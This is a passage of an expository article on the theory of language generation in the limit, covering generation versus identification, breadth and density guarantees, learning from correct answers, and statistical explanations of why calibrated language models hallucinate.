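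Every later output is even, but the generator never identifies K as the set of even numbers. The set of all positive integers remains critical forever, because no even number contradicts it. If K had been the set of all positive integers and the text had begun the same way, the generator would have produced the same outputs, and the first would have been true.

The generator could have avoided its error at the first step by outputting only multiples of 4, which all three candidates contain. The general rule can't rely on this, because it must also work for infinite lists, where it can't examine every candidate before its first output. On an infinite list, the generator may also stay overcautious forever, because new critical candidates can keep appearing inside K and restrict its outputs to sparser and sparser parts of K.

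The rule as stated requires the generator to determine whether one infinite set lies inside another, which it can't do by asking about individual statements. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's final algorithm therefore compares candidates only on the first m statements of the domain. It raises m until the last candidate that looks critical on those statements has an unseen member among them, then outputs that member. If raising m shows that the candidate isn't critical, the algorithm falls back to an earlier one. This can happen at most t − 1 times at step t, so the search always ends. Once K is permanently critical, the output is true because the chosen candidate contains nothing among the first m statements that K lacks.

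*GenLimitLib* (Li and Zhang, 2026) formalised this theory in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The version of the theorem that ignores computation took only about 330 lines.

### Collections that don't fit on a list

If every infinite set of statements is a candidate, no generator succeeds. An adversary presents a statement and waits for the generator's output. If the output hasn't appeared in the text, the adversary permanently excludes it. The adversary then presents a new statement that it hasn't excluded, and repeats this process forever. K is the set of all the statements the adversary presents, so each output was either false or already in the text.

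Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Language Generation in the Limit*, determine exactly which collections allow generation, whether or not they fit on a list. It must be possible to assign each candidate L a finite set of its members, T(L), called a witness. A candidate is active if all of its witness has appeared and it contains every example so far,

T(L) ⊆ S ⊆ L,

where S is the sample. The condition is that whenever any candidates are active, all the active ones together have infinitely many statements in common.

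If such witnesses exist, the generator outputs an unseen statement that all the active candidates share. K's witness eventually appears, and K stays active from then on, so every later output is true.

The converse is harder to prove because a generator's output might depend on the order or repetition of the examples. Li and colleagues convert any successful generator into one that depends only on the set of examples. They show that each candidate L then has a finite witness such that the generator is correct on every finite sample that contains the witness and lies inside L. Suppose the active candidates had only a finite set C in common. Given C as its sample, the generator would have to output a statement outside C that belongs to all of them, which is impossible because C already contains every statement they share.

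A tell-tale has to rule out every smaller candidate inside L, but a witness can leave many candidates active as long as they share enough. For example, suppose the lamp was lit on every odd day or on every even day, and possibly on any of the others. There are too many of these candidates to list, but the generator can count how many consecutive odd days, starting from day 1, appear in the sample, and do the same for even days from day 2. It then outputs an unseen day of the kind with the longer run. If the lamp was off on some even day, the even run can never get past that day, while the odd run keeps growing. Li and colleagues prove that no fixed size is large enough for all the witnesses in this collection, whereas one statement per candidate is enough for every countable collection.

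They also show that a program can generate from a single set exactly when some program can list an infinite part of that set. No program can list all the truths of arithmetic, but a program can still generate from them, because it can list the theorems of a proof system that proves only truths, and there are infinitely many of these theorems.

### A number of examples fixed in advance

Generation in the limit requires the generator to stop making errors eventually, but puts no bound on how many examples that takes. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove a stronger result for finite collections. For each one, there is a number of distinct examples, fixed in advance, after which the generator never errs, whichever candidate is K and whatever the order of the text. Later work calls this uniform generation. For identification, no such number exists even for some collections of two candidates.

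Suppose the lamp was lit on days 1 to 10 and then either on every even day or on every odd day. If the first ten examples cover only days 1 to 10, any new statement is false in one of the two cases, so no generator can be sure of being right. An eleventh distinct example shows which case is true.

Let m* be the largest number of statements shared by any group of candidates that has only finitely many statements in common. After m* + 1 distinct examples, the candidates still consistent share more than m* statements, so they must share infinitely many. The closure is then infinite, and the generator can keep producing new true statements from it forever. Only m* examples are not enough, because the adversary can present exactly the statements shared by a group that shares m* of them, and every new statement is then false for some candidate in that group.

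*Generation Through the Lens of Learning Theory* (Li, Raman and Tewari, 2025) extends this analysis to infinite collections, where the shared finite sets may have no largest size. It also introduces non-uniform generation, in which the required number of examples can depend on K but not on the order of the text. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (Charikar and Pabbaraju, 2025) proves that every countable collection allows non-uniform generation. But no algorithm can achieve it using only questions about whether a candidate contains a statement, even when there are just two candidates.

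That does not conflict with Kleinberg and Mullainathan's method for finite collections, which asks only such questions. Their method searches for an unseen statement that all the consistent candidates share. If it starts before enough examples have arrived, there may be no such statement, and it searches forever without producing an output.

### Prompts

Users of a language model choose what it should talk about. Kleinberg and Mullainathan represent this by giving the generator a prompt at each step and requiring it to output a new member of K that begins with the prompt. They first assume that every candidate contains infinitely many continuations of every prompt. The generator then only has to search the last critical candidate until it finds an unseen member that begins with the prompt. It succeeds in the limit, even on prompts that don't match the beginning of any example.

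A weaker assumption is that K contains at least one unseen continuation of the prompt. The last critical candidate may then contain no such continuation, so the algorithm must be able to check for one before searching. A program can make this check for context-free languages, but Kleinberg and Mullainathan leave open exactly when generation is possible under this assumption.

If the generator has to complete prompts, there may be no number of examples, fixed in advance, that is always enough, even with only two candidates. Suppose lamp A was lit every day, and lamp B was lit either on all the odd days or on all the even days. The generator could see a million true statements about lamp A and then get the prompt "lamp B was lit on day". Any completion would be false in one of the two cases. Without prompts, the generator could avoid error by talking only about lamp A, so the guarantee for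 finite collections partly depends on the generator being free to choose its subject.

Butoi and Cotterell (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Language Generation in the Limit*, recover a fixed number of required examples by counting only those that begin with the prompt. By that count, one statement about lamp B is enough. This is a reasonable measure of difficulty, but it guarantees nothing about subjects the examples haven't covered.

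### How large the number can be

The number m* + 1 can be very large even for a few simple candidates. *Language Generation in the Limit: Complexity Barriers and Implications for Learning* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with an alphabet of n letters, numbered from 1. In the first language, each odd-numbered letter occurs at most once in a string and each even-numbered letter at least once. In the second, these conditions are swapped. Both languages are infinite, but a string belongs to both only if it contains every letter exactly once. With ten letters there are 10! = 3,628,800 such strings, and an adversary can present all of them before showing any string that distinguishes the two languages.

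For regular languages, Arenas and colleagues derive a bound from the size of the machines that recognise them. Suppose there are c candidates, each recognised by a machine with at most s states, over an alphabet of a letters. One larger machine can run all c machines at once, using at most sᶜ states. If the candidates have only finitely many strings in common, none of these strings can have sᶜ or more letters. A string that long would take the larger machine through the same state twice, and repeating the loop would produce infinitely many shared strings. The candidates therefore share fewer than

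a^(sᶜ)

strings, and that many examples are enough. For four machines with ten states each and a two-letter alphabet, this is 2^10,000, a number with 3,011 digits. Arenas and colleagues also construct collections for which growth of this double-exponential kind is unavoidable.

For context-free languages, the number of examples needed always exists, but no program can compute it from the grammars, even for two languages. Given any program, Arenas and colleagues build two grammars whose shared strings are records of the program's complete run. One grammar checks half of the steps and the other checks the rest. Each step also carries one of two marks, so the grammars share exactly 2ᵗ strings if the program halts after t steps, and none if it never halts. A computable bound on the number of examples would therefore limit how long the program could run before halting, which would solve the halting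 problem.

Even when a collection of languages is identifiable in the limit, generating from it can require many examples. Arenas and colleagues show that some finite collections of pattern languages, which are identifiable in the limit, need exponentially many.

Butoi and Cotterell found a smaller bound for languages recognised by machines that can stay in a state but can never return to one they have left. If the languages share only finitely many strings, at least one machine must move to a new state at every letter of a shared string. Each machine can do so at most s − 1 times, so a shared string has at most c(s − 1) letters. In the example with four machines, the bound falls from 2^10,000 to 2³⁷, or about 137 billion. They also show that letting the generator ask whether particular statements belong to K can reduce the number exponentially, although for some collections it makes little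 difference until only one candidate remains.

These numbers measure the time until the last possible error on the worst text, not how many errors occur. Butoi and Cotterell report another result from 2026, that some generator makes at most log₂ c errors in total on any collection of c candidates. In the example with ten letters, that is at most one error, but it may come after more than three million examples, and the generator cannot tell whether it has already happened.

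Limited computation and memory are further obstacles. According to Butoi and Cotterell, a standard cryptographic assumption implies that for some collections every efficient learner makes many errors. The generators described here also store every example, which Kleinberg and colleagues consider unrealistic.

### Learning to answer from correct answers

Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, study a learner that sees questions, each paired with one of its correct answers, and must then answer new questions. They argue that this is the task in supervised fine-tuning, the stage after pretraining in which developers train a model on questions with expert answers. A question may have millions of correct answers, and the learner needs to give only one.

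They assume the learner has a finite list R of candidates, one of which is right. Each candidate specifies the correct answers to every question. The expert may choose among the correct answers in any way. This assumption is weaker than assuming a finite list of possible experts, each with a fixed way of choosing.

The usual training method is maximum likelihood, which selects the model that gives the observed answers the highest probability. Joshi and colleagues show that it can fail even with only two candidate rules for which answers are correct. Under the first rule, 0 is the only correct answer to every question, while the second also allows 1. If the first rule is right, every answer the learner sees is 0. A model that answers 0 to the questions in the training data and 1 to all others gives those answers the highest possible probability, yet it is wrong on every new question. The second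 rule is then too general, but the learner can't rule it out from correct answers alone. A learner that always answers 0 makes no mistakes, because 0 is correct under both rules.

Maximum likelihood can also fail if we assume that the expert chooses evenly among the correct answers, which makes it favour smaller candidates. Suppose the right candidate accepts 101 answers to the only question, a rival accepts 100, and the two have one answer in common. If the expert always gives that answer, maximum likelihood selects the rival, because the answer has probability 1/100 under the rival and 1/101 under the right candidate. A model that then chooses evenly among the rival's answers is right only 1% of the time. Favouring smaller candidates helped Horning's learner because the examples followed the probabilities it assumed.

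Joshi and colleagues' own method gives each candidate a weight of 1 at the start. For each question, the learner chooses the answer whose supporting candidates have the greatest total weight. It then sees the expert's answer, without being told whether its own was correct, and updates the weights in two ways:

- It removes every candidate that rejects the expert's answer.
- It doubles the weight of every remaining candidate that rejects the learner's answer.

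The total weight never rises. Doubling adds the weight of the candidates that accept only the expert's answer, and the removals include all the candidates that accept only the learner's. The second group weighs at least as much as the first, because the learner chose the answer with the most support. The right candidate is never removed, and its weight doubles with each mistake. After M mistakes its weight is 2ᴹ, which can't exceed the starting total of |R|, so

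M ≤ log₂ |R|.

With a million candidates, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes, however many questions there are. Without the doubling, a simple majority vote among the remaining candidates can make a number of mistakes proportional to |R|.

The same argument gives the bound on a generator's errors when every example in the text is new. At each step, the generator must then produce a true statement that has not yet been presented, and the next example is a correct answer.

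If the questions are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the number of examples needed for an error rate of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ is at most of the order

(log |R| + log(1/δ)) / ε.

To get this guarantee, the learner runs the method once through the examples and answers each new question with the weights from a randomly chosen point in that run. If the expert sometimes errs, the learner can still do almost as well, but in the worst case the bound grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. If the learner may give three answers and only one has to be correct, the limit on mistakes halves.

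The bound doesn't depend on how many correct answers a question has. But the method is far from practical for large models. If the candidates are all possible settings of a network with N parameters of 32 bits each, log₂ |R| is at most 32N, and the method may have to track up to 2^(32N) weights.

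## How much of the truth a generator can cover

A generator can avoid errors by drawing on a small part of K. *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a generator that should produce positive integers but outputs only powers of 10. All its outputs are correct, but it never produces 7 or 12. Machine learning researchers call this kind of narrowing mode collapse.

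Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm, which outputs members of the last critical candidate, can narrow in this way. Suppose that in "fading world n" a lamp was lit every day up to day n, and after that only on days that are powers of 10. The list of candidates starts with the world where the lamp was lit every day, followed by fading worlds 1, 2, 3 and so on. Let K be the first candidate, and let the text run 1, 10, 2, 100, 3, 1,000, and so on. The generator first outputs day 2. From the second step on, the last critical candidate is a fading world whose only days still missing from the text are powers of 10, so the generator outputs the next one. After a million examples, the text has covered the first 500,000 days, while the generator has added only day 2 and a long series of powers of 10.

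### Ways to measure breadth

Breadth is the extent to which a generator's outputs cover K. The strictest definitions concern the set of everything the generator might output at a single step. A generator has exact breadth if, from some step on, this set always contains every truth that hasn't yet appeared in the text and no falsehoods. Approximate breadth also forbids falsehoods, but the set may leave out finitely many truths.

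Density is a more forgiving measure, and it covers the whole run. Put the truths in a fixed order k₁, k₂, k₃, ..., for example by importance, and let O be the set of all truths that the generator ever outputs before they appear in the text. The share of the first N truths that it covers is

|O ∩ {k₁, …, k_N}| / N.

This share may keep rising and falling as N grows. The lower density is the lowest level it keeps returning to, and the upper density is the highest.

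Suppose K contains every day and O contains the days whose numbers have an even number of digits, which are 10 to 99, 1,000 to 9,999 and so on. O covers 90 of the first 99 days, or 91%, but only 90 of the first 999, or 9%. Its share rises back to 91% at day 9,999 and falls to 9% again at day 99,999. O's upper density is 10/11 and its lower density is 1/11. The powers of 10 have density 0 by either measure, so a set that contains every day except those has density 1, although it misses infinitely many truths and therefore lacks approximate breadth.

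### Exact breadth requires tell-tales

In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis and colleagues proved that if no learner can identify a collection, no generator in a large class can achieve exact breadth on it. The class contains every generator for which a program can determine whether a given statement is a possible output. Language models belong to this class because they write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each according to computed probabilities. To check a sentence, a program can go through it token by token and test whether the model gives each one a probability above zero after the tokens before it.

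This definition covers every string a model could output, however unlikely. A model that gives every token a nonzero probability could produce any string, so it counts as hallucinating from the start.

The proof uses a generator with exact breadth to label statements. It labels a statement true if it has appeared in the text or the generator could output it, and false otherwise. At step n, a learner compares these labels with the first n candidates on the first n statements, and names the first candidate that agrees. Once the labels are right, every wrong candidate before K eventually disagrees with one of them. The learner therefore identifies K, which is possible only if every candidate has a tell-tale. Conversely, if a learner can identify K, a generator can output all of K's unseen members.

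Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On Characterizations for Language Generation*, extended the result to all generators by running Gold's adversary against them directly. If a candidate L has no tell-tale, the adversary presents members of a smaller candidate inside L until the generator's possible outputs are exactly the members of that smaller candidate not yet presented. The adversary then presents the next member of L, picks a new smaller candidate that contains everything presented so far, and repeats. As in Gold's proof, the generator fails either on one of the smaller candidates or on L.

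This argument uses only the fact that one set can't be exactly right for two different candidates, so it applies to any property that a generator can have for at most one candidate at a time. For example, tell-tales are still required if we allow false outputs and ask only that the generator's error rate be lower for K than for every other candidate.

Approximate breadth requires less, since a single set can contain all but finitely many members of each of two different candidates. Each candidate L must have a finite subset T such that any candidate that contains T and is a subset of L lacks only finitely many members of L. Kalavasis and colleagues call this the weak Angluin condition. It matches Tabe and Zeugmann's condition for identification when the final guess may have finitely many errors.

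The lamp that was lit every day except at most one meets the weak condition. A generator can output all days after the latest one seen, instead of just the next day. This set eventually contains no falsehoods and always misses only finitely many truths. The fading lamp fails even the weak condition, because in each fading world the lamp is unlit on infinitely many days.

The generator for the lamp with one possible gap never stops changing its set. A stable generator eventually keeps the same set forever, as a model does when its training ends. Stability makes approximate breadth as hard as exact breadth. Suppose a stable generator succeeds when the lamp was lit every day. By the locking argument, its set stops changing after some finite sample, whatever further days appear. That set misses only finitely many days, so it contains some day i outside the sample. If the lamp was off on day i,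 the text can begin with the same sample, and the generator will then wrongly include day i forever.

The following table gives the conditions that Kalavasis and colleagues found for countable collections.

| The set offered from some step on | If it may keep changing | If it must settle |
|---|---|---|
| all unseen truths, no falsehoods | tell-tales | tell-tales |
| all but finitely many truths, no falsehoods | weak condition | tell-tales |
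| all but finitely many truths, finitely many falsehoods | weak condition | weak condition |
| infinitely many truths, no falsehoods | always possible | not always possible |

The conditions for exact and approximate breadth stay the same when the examples are drawn at random. Adding false statements labelled as false would remove the obstacle, because it makes every countable collection identifiable.

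### Why half is the limit

The result is much better when measured by the density of all the generator's outputs, because over a long run it can cover many truths even if the set it draws on is sometimes sparse. *Density Measures for Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2025) gives an algorithm that makes finitely many errors and achieves a lower density of at least 1/8 on every countable collection. Later that year, *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2025) raised the guarantee to 1/2, which is the best possible.

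No deterministic generator can guarantee coverage of more than 1/2, even if it is given K. Suppose the lamp was lit every day, and both the generator and the adversary are given this fact. The adversary always presents the earliest day that neither has used. For example, the adversary presents day 1, the generator outputs day 2, the adversary presents day 3, and so on. Whatever the generator does, the adversary presents at least half of the first N days, and repeating those days does not count toward the generator's coverage.

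The limit therefore comes from the rules of the game, not from the generator's ignorance of K. If the generator may output C statements for each example, the limit is C/(C + 1), or 10/11 for ten outputs. Cai and colleagues show that the limit is 1 − 1/e, about 63%, if the adversary must fix the order of the text in advance and the generator may use randomness. *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations* (Strauss, Butoi and Cotterell, 2026) shows that a generator can cover everything if some fixed share of its outputs, however small, may repeat earlier statements.

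The fading lamp illustrates how a generator can reach 1/2 without knowing K. The generator guesses the smallest fading world that fits the text and normally outputs the earliest unused day in that world. When the text contradicts its guess for the kth time, the generator instead outputs the earliest unused day at each of the next k steps, whether or not that day belongs to a fading world. If K is a fading world, the text can contradict the guess only finitely often, so the errors stop. If K is "every day", the contradictions never stop, and the runs of these outputs grow longer.

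Between two bursts, the adversary can take at most one ordinary day for which the generator takes none in return. But the first million days leave room for only about 1,400 completed bursts, since

1 + 2 + … + 1,400 ≈ 980,000.

The generator's losses thus approach zero as a share of the total. Cai and colleagues use the same kind of delay for all countable collections. Their algorithm moves further down the chain of critical candidates only after its current guess has stood for a period that grows exponentially.

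For the fading lamp, the generator can't avoid switching between bold and cautious guesses. As long as the text fits fading world n, K may be that world, so the generator must eventually draw only on that world. An adversary can wait until it does, reveal the next ordinary day, and wait again. If K is "every day", the generator's set therefore has density 0 at infinitely many steps. Kleinberg and Wei prove that, for every countable collection, some algorithm nevertheless guesses K itself at infinitely many steps and makes only finitely many guesses that aren't contained in K.

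The guarantee shrinks if the text never includes some of the truths. Kleinberg and Wei show that if the text presents only a part of K with lower density α, the best density a generator can guarantee is α/2. For example, if the text contains a fifth of all truths, the best guarantee is a tenth of all truths.

A generator with good overall density might still cover almost no truths about a particular subject, even if it covers half of all truths. Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, therefore measure coverage in every sufficiently long stretch of K. The best guarantee by this measure depends on the collection and can take any value from 0 to 1/2. If the statements are points in a space of two or more dimensions, as when a model represents sentences by lists of numbers, the best generator for one candidate may do worse than necessary on another,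 so the designer must choose which possible truths matter more.

### Errors that never stop

All these generators eventually stop making errors, unlike real language models. Panigrahi and colleagues define the hallucination rate as the limiting share of steps at which the output is wrong. On countable collections, a generator can always achieve a density of 1/2 with only finitely many errors, so their hierarchy of hallucination rates concerns only uncountable collections.

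Such a rate arises with a lamp that was lit for whole weeks at a time, in any infinite set of weeks. Each example in the text is a day when the lamp was lit, and must be new. Once one day of a week has appeared, the other six days are also true, and the generator can output one that hasn't appeared. But the adversary can finish each week before starting another. After every seventh example, the generator then has to guess a day in a week with no examples yet, and the adversary can leave the lamp off for that week. One output in seven is wrong, however long the text continues, and no generator can guarantee a lower rate. If we replace the weeks with periods of one day, two days, three days and so on, the errors still never stop, but their rate falls to zero.

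Panigrahi and colleagues prove that rate and breadth can vary independently. For any rate above 0 and up to 1, and any density from 0 to 1/2, there is a collection on which that rate is the lowest achievable and that density the highest.

On countable collections, a generator that never stops making errors can cover more of the truth if the text never includes some truths. Strauss and colleagues measure precision, the share of outputs that are true, and recall, the share of truths that the generator outputs. Suppose a generator uses steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on to output the next unused statement in the whole domain, true or false, and uses a safe method at all other steps. These guesses add at most 20 errors in the first million steps, so precision still tends to 1. The generator also eventually outputs every truth missing from the text. If the text contains a tenth of the truths, recall is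 therefore at least 90%, whereas a generator that must stop making errors can guarantee only 5%.

This improvement doesn't come from learning anything about K, because the extra outputs just run through every possible statement. They also come extremely slowly, with the thousandth guess at step 2⁹⁹⁹ on the schedule above. That guess still counts fully toward density, which doesn't depend on when an output occurs.

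Ganju, McVoy and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation*, add deadlines, so that the ith truth counts only if the generator outputs it by step D(i). They prove that for some countable collection, every generator that eventually stops making errors has a timely lower density of 0, however generous the deadlines.

The fading lamp has the structure that the proof needs. Let D(i) = i², so the deadline for day i is step i², and suppose the text has so far fitted fading world 1,000. The adversary continues with that world until the generator stops producing days outside it. Suppose the generator has produced 1,000 days outside it by then. The adversary continues with the same world until step 10¹⁴, when the deadlines for the first 10 million days have passed. At most 2,007 of those days, or about 0.02%, can have met their deadlines: the 1,000 outside the fading world,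 days 1 to 1,000, and a few powers of 10. The adversary then reveals day 1,001 and repeats the process with a longer wait.

If errors may continue at a rate that tends to zero, a randomised generator can achieve a timely density of 1/2 on every countable collection, provided that the deadlines grow faster than any fixed multiple of i. The generator must make roughly as many errors as the number of deadlines that have passed. With D(i) = i², 1,000 deadlines have passed by step 1,000,000, so the error rate is about 0.1%. By step 100 million, the error rate is about 0.01%. With D(i) = 10i, the same calculation gives 10% at every step, so Ganju and colleagues can rule out timely coverage for such deadlines if the error rate must tend to zero.

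### Valuable theorems among provable ones

In mathematics, a program can check proofs, so a generator can avoid false outputs without giving up breadth. In *Flood and Harvest*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) study the remaining difficulty, which is generating statements that are valuable as well as provable. F is the set of provable statements, and H is an unknown subset of valuable ones. The generator can check whether any statement belongs to F, but its examples come from the mathematical literature, which contains only part of H. Each output is valuable, trivial (provable but worthless) or outside F. A true statement that the axioms leave undecided counts as an error because it has no proof.

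As an example of a triviality, Li and colleagues used a script to produce an equation containing the golden ratio and the Riemann zeta function. The equation is just a complicated way of writing 1 + 1 = 2, but a checker accepts it just as it accepts an important theorem.

The checker doesn't change which collections allow exact breadth over H. If two candidates for H lie inside the same F, the checker gives the same answers for both, so it can't help the generator choose between them. But it does let the generator offer all of F's unseen members, which covers every valuable theorem without including anything unprovable. For some collections, this is impossible without a checker.

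Li and colleagues' main result is that letting a generator output infinitely many trivialities can increase how many of the valuable statements it covers. Suppose the literature contains a share α of the valuable statements, H. On the collections they construct to show this, a generator that outputs only finitely many trivialities can cover at most α/2 of H. If it may output infinitely many, it can cover 1 − α/2 of H, even if trivialities' share of its output tends to zero. With α = 0.2, coverage rises from at most 10% to 90%.

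The lower figure follows because the same literature could record all of H, the set of valuable statements, or only part of it. If it records all of H, a generator that keeps producing unrecorded statements produces infinitely many trivialities. If it records only part, a generator that stops producing them covers only finitely many of the unrecorded valuable statements, and it must output recorded ones before the literature does to cover them. To reach the higher figure, the generator occasionally outputs the next unused provable statement. It eventually covers the whole unrecorded share, 1 − α, and half of the recorded share, α/2.

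This is again an exhaustive search, now limited to provable statements. If the generator outputs about √N of these statements in its first N steps, it reaches the millionth statement on its list after about a trillion steps. It also doesn't identify which outputs are valuable, so someone still has to find them.

### Models that may decline to answer

Kalavasis and colleagues mention a model whose only output is "I am a language model". This model never hallucinates but is useless, as is a model that declines every question. Suppose users ask whether the lamp was lit on a given day, and the model either answers yes or declines to answer. The statements it would affirm at a given moment correspond to the set that a generator offers. Approximate breadth then means that the model affirms no falsehoods and all but finitely many of the truths.

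Suppose the fading lamp was in fact lit every day. For any model that must eventually stop affirming falsehoods, an adversary can choose a text that brings the model, infinitely often, to a stage where it declines to answer for almost every day. The density guarantee of 1/2 counts outputs from the whole run, so it is little help to someone who asks at such a stage.

How much the refusals matter depends on what people ask. The model affirms only what its examples imply, which is the smallest fading world that contains them, so it never affirms a falsehood. Suppose the text consists of random draws, and questions about true days follow the same distribution. By the calculation for the original lamp, 59 examples are then enough for the model to answer at least 95% of these questions, with 95% confidence. If people instead ask mostly about days that the text rarely mentions, the same model may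 decline almost every time.

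## Why models fitted to true text still produce falsehoods

The 2025 OpenAI paper "Why Language Models Hallucinate" describes asking the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, who co-wrote the paper, and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave three different wrong dates. Overgeneralisation doesn't explain this kind of error well, because a text that gives someone's birthday also rules out the other 364 dates. Birthdays are arbitrary, so a learner can't infer the birthday of a person it hasn't encountered from other people's birthdays, however many it has seen.

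*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) offers a second theory of hallucination, based on statistics instead of identification in the limit. It starts from the difference between predicting text and asserting it. One of its examples is a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard is right to suggest "sandwich" after "tuna", but a program that writes whole sentences from such suggestions will invent lunches, nearly all of which never happened. Pretraining optimises a model for prediction, and the model then uses the same probabilities to generate text.

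Good predictions are calibrated, which means that the predicted probabilities match the frequencies of events. When a calibrated forecaster predicts a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time. Kalai and Vempala call a language model calibrated if the pieces of information it generates with a given probability are, on average, equally common in natural text. They prove that such a model must hallucinate arbitrary facts at a rate close to the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, even if the training text contains no errors.

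Facts that appear only once indicate how many facts are still missing. If we set aside one of N random examples, its fact is absent from the other N − 1 exactly when it appears once among all N. The expected share of examples whose fact appears once therefore equals the chance that, after N − 1 examples, the next one contains an unseen fact. This estimate goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the examples contain facts that appear once, about a fifth of new text on the subject will concern facts the model hasn't seen. A calibrated model has to assign about that much probability to unseen statements, even though it can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones.

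### Turning a generator into a classifier

The 2025 paper from OpenAI extends this result to errors of every kind by comparing generation with classification. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors, both finite. The training text follows a distribution p that assigns zero probability to every error. The model's distribution is p̂, and its error rate, err, is the total probability that p̂ assigns to E.

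In the "Is-It-Valid" problem, a classifier receives a statement and has to judge whether it is valid. Half the time the statement is a draw from p, and half the time it is an error picked evenly from E. Any language model can serve as such a classifier. It accepts a statement x as valid if

p̂(x) > 1/|E|,

and rejects it otherwise. If err_iiv is the share of statements that this classifier misjudges, then

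err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

The first correction, |V|/|E|, is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The second, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probabilities that p̂ and p give to the statements above the threshold.

The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. The first kind is accepting an error as valid. Each error the classifier accepts appears in the Is-It-Valid problem with probability 1/(2|E|), while the model generates it with probability above 1/|E|. The model therefore generates these errors at least twice as often as they appear in the problem.

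The other mistakes are valid statements that the classifier rejects. Doubling their share of the Is-It-Valid problem gives the share of the training text that lies at or below the threshold. The model gives statements at or below the threshold the same total probability, to within δ. At most |V|/|E| of this probability can go to valid statements, since there are only |V| of them and each gets at most 1/|E|. The rest goes to errors.

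Suppose there are 1,000 people whose birthdays are equally common in the text, and the training examples cover 800 of them. There are then 1,000 valid statements and 364,000 errors. The table applies the bound to four possible models.

| What the model generates | 2 · err_iiv | δ | Lower bound | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seen birthdays 80% of the time, otherwise a random date for an unseen person | 20% | 0 | 19.7% | 19.9% |
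| any person with any date, all equally likely | 100% | 0 | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| only seen birthdays | 20% | 20% | none | 0 |
| seen birthdays 80% of the time, otherwise "I don't know" | 20% | 20% | none | 0 |

The first model gives each statement about an unseen person a probability of 1/365,000, just below the threshold of 1/364,000, so the classifier rejects all of them, including the 200 true ones. The second model contains no information about which statements are true but has δ = 0, so calibration in this sense is a weak requirement. The last two models never produce falsehoods, but they put all their probability on statements above the threshold, which make up only 80% of the text.

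### Why pretraining keeps a model calibrated

Pretraining tries to minimise the average of −ln p̂(x) over the text, which is large when the model gives low probability to what people actually wrote. Let A be the set of statements above the threshold. If we multiply the model's probabilities for A by a factor s and rescale everything to add up to one, this average changes by

−p(A) · ln s + ln(1 + (s − 1) · p̂(A)).

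At s = 1 the slope of this expression is p̂(A) − p(A), whose size is δ. So if δ isn't zero, a small change in s lowers the loss, and training hasn't reached a minimum. For example, if a model gives 90% of its probability to familiar statements that make up only 80% of the text, shifting some of that probability to unfamiliar statements would improve its predictions.

The argument assumes that the model is flexible enough to make such an adjustment, and it measures loss on fresh text. A model that only repeated its training examples would have a low loss on them but an infinite loss on any new fact. Calibration therefore follows from successful generalisation, and the bound may not hold for a model that has only memorised its data.

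OpenAI reported that the pretrained GPT-4's probabilities closely matched its accuracy on multiple-choice questions, and that reinforcement learning made the match worse. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that calibration on such a test differs from calibration of the information a model generates, so these results are indirect evidence for the second kind of calibration.

### The bound for birthdays

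The OpenAI paper also covers prompts and abstentions. In its model of arbitrary facts, each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of all the others. The training text sometimes gives that answer and sometimes says "I don't know", which also counts as valid. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that the text answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, N. If every question has at least m wrong answers, then with a probability of at least 99%, any learning method produces a model with

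err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

For birthdays m is 364. Suppose a fifth of the training examples are one-offs and the model is perfectly calibrated. With one million examples, the bound is

0.2 − 0.0055 − 0.1179 ≈ 0.077,

so the model errs at least 7.7% of the time. With 100 million examples, the third term shrinks to 0.0146 and the bound rises to 18.0%. With 10,000 examples, that term exceeds 0.2 and the theorem guarantees nothing.

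More data raise the bound here only because the singleton rate stays fixed while the allowance for chance shrinks. In practice, more examples about the same people would usually lower the singleton rate. The bound is close to the best possible for large N. A calibrated model can memorise every birthday it has seen. For other people, it can abstain as often as the text does and otherwise name a random date. With 100 million examples, this model's error rate is at most about 20.1%, again with a probability of at least 99%.

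The main step in the proof is to imagine that chance picks the unseen birthdays only after training has ended. This changes nothing, because the training data carry no information about them. Suppose the classifier accepts k of the 365 dates for an unseen person. It rejects the correct date with probability (365 − k)/365, and on average it accepts a share k/365 of the wrong ones. Since valid statements and errors each make up half of the problem, its average error rate on this person is

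½ · (365 − k)/365 + ½ · k/365 = ½,

whatever k is. The classifier does no better than a coin flip, and doubling one half gives the full share of unseen facts.

### What labels would change

Labelled falsehoods would do little to help a model in this position. Suppose the data contained 100 false dates for a person, each labelled as false, but not the correct date. That would leave 265 possible dates, and a random guess among them would be wrong 264 times out of 265. Only labelling the correct date, or all the others, would identify it, and either would supply the missing fact.

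Unlimited data would remove the error, because every fact would eventually appear. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) analyzes large but finite sets of error-free text, and states that a perfect predictor trained on an infinite amount of such text would generate no falsehoods. The paper is a later version of the OpenAI paper and was published in *Nature*.

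Gold's limit, by contrast, persists with unlimited data but disappears when examples are labeled true or false. No learner can identify the lamp worlds from true examples alone, yet they are easy to approximate from random draws. Birthdays are hard to approximate, even though no possible set of birthdays properly contains another.

The two accounts are compatible because they concern different tasks. A predictor that matched the frequencies of an infinite text would assign the right probability to every statement, including zero to the false ones. But after any finite number of examples, it might still be unclear whether a missing statement was false or merely rare. Gold's learner has to settle that question permanently after finitely many examples.

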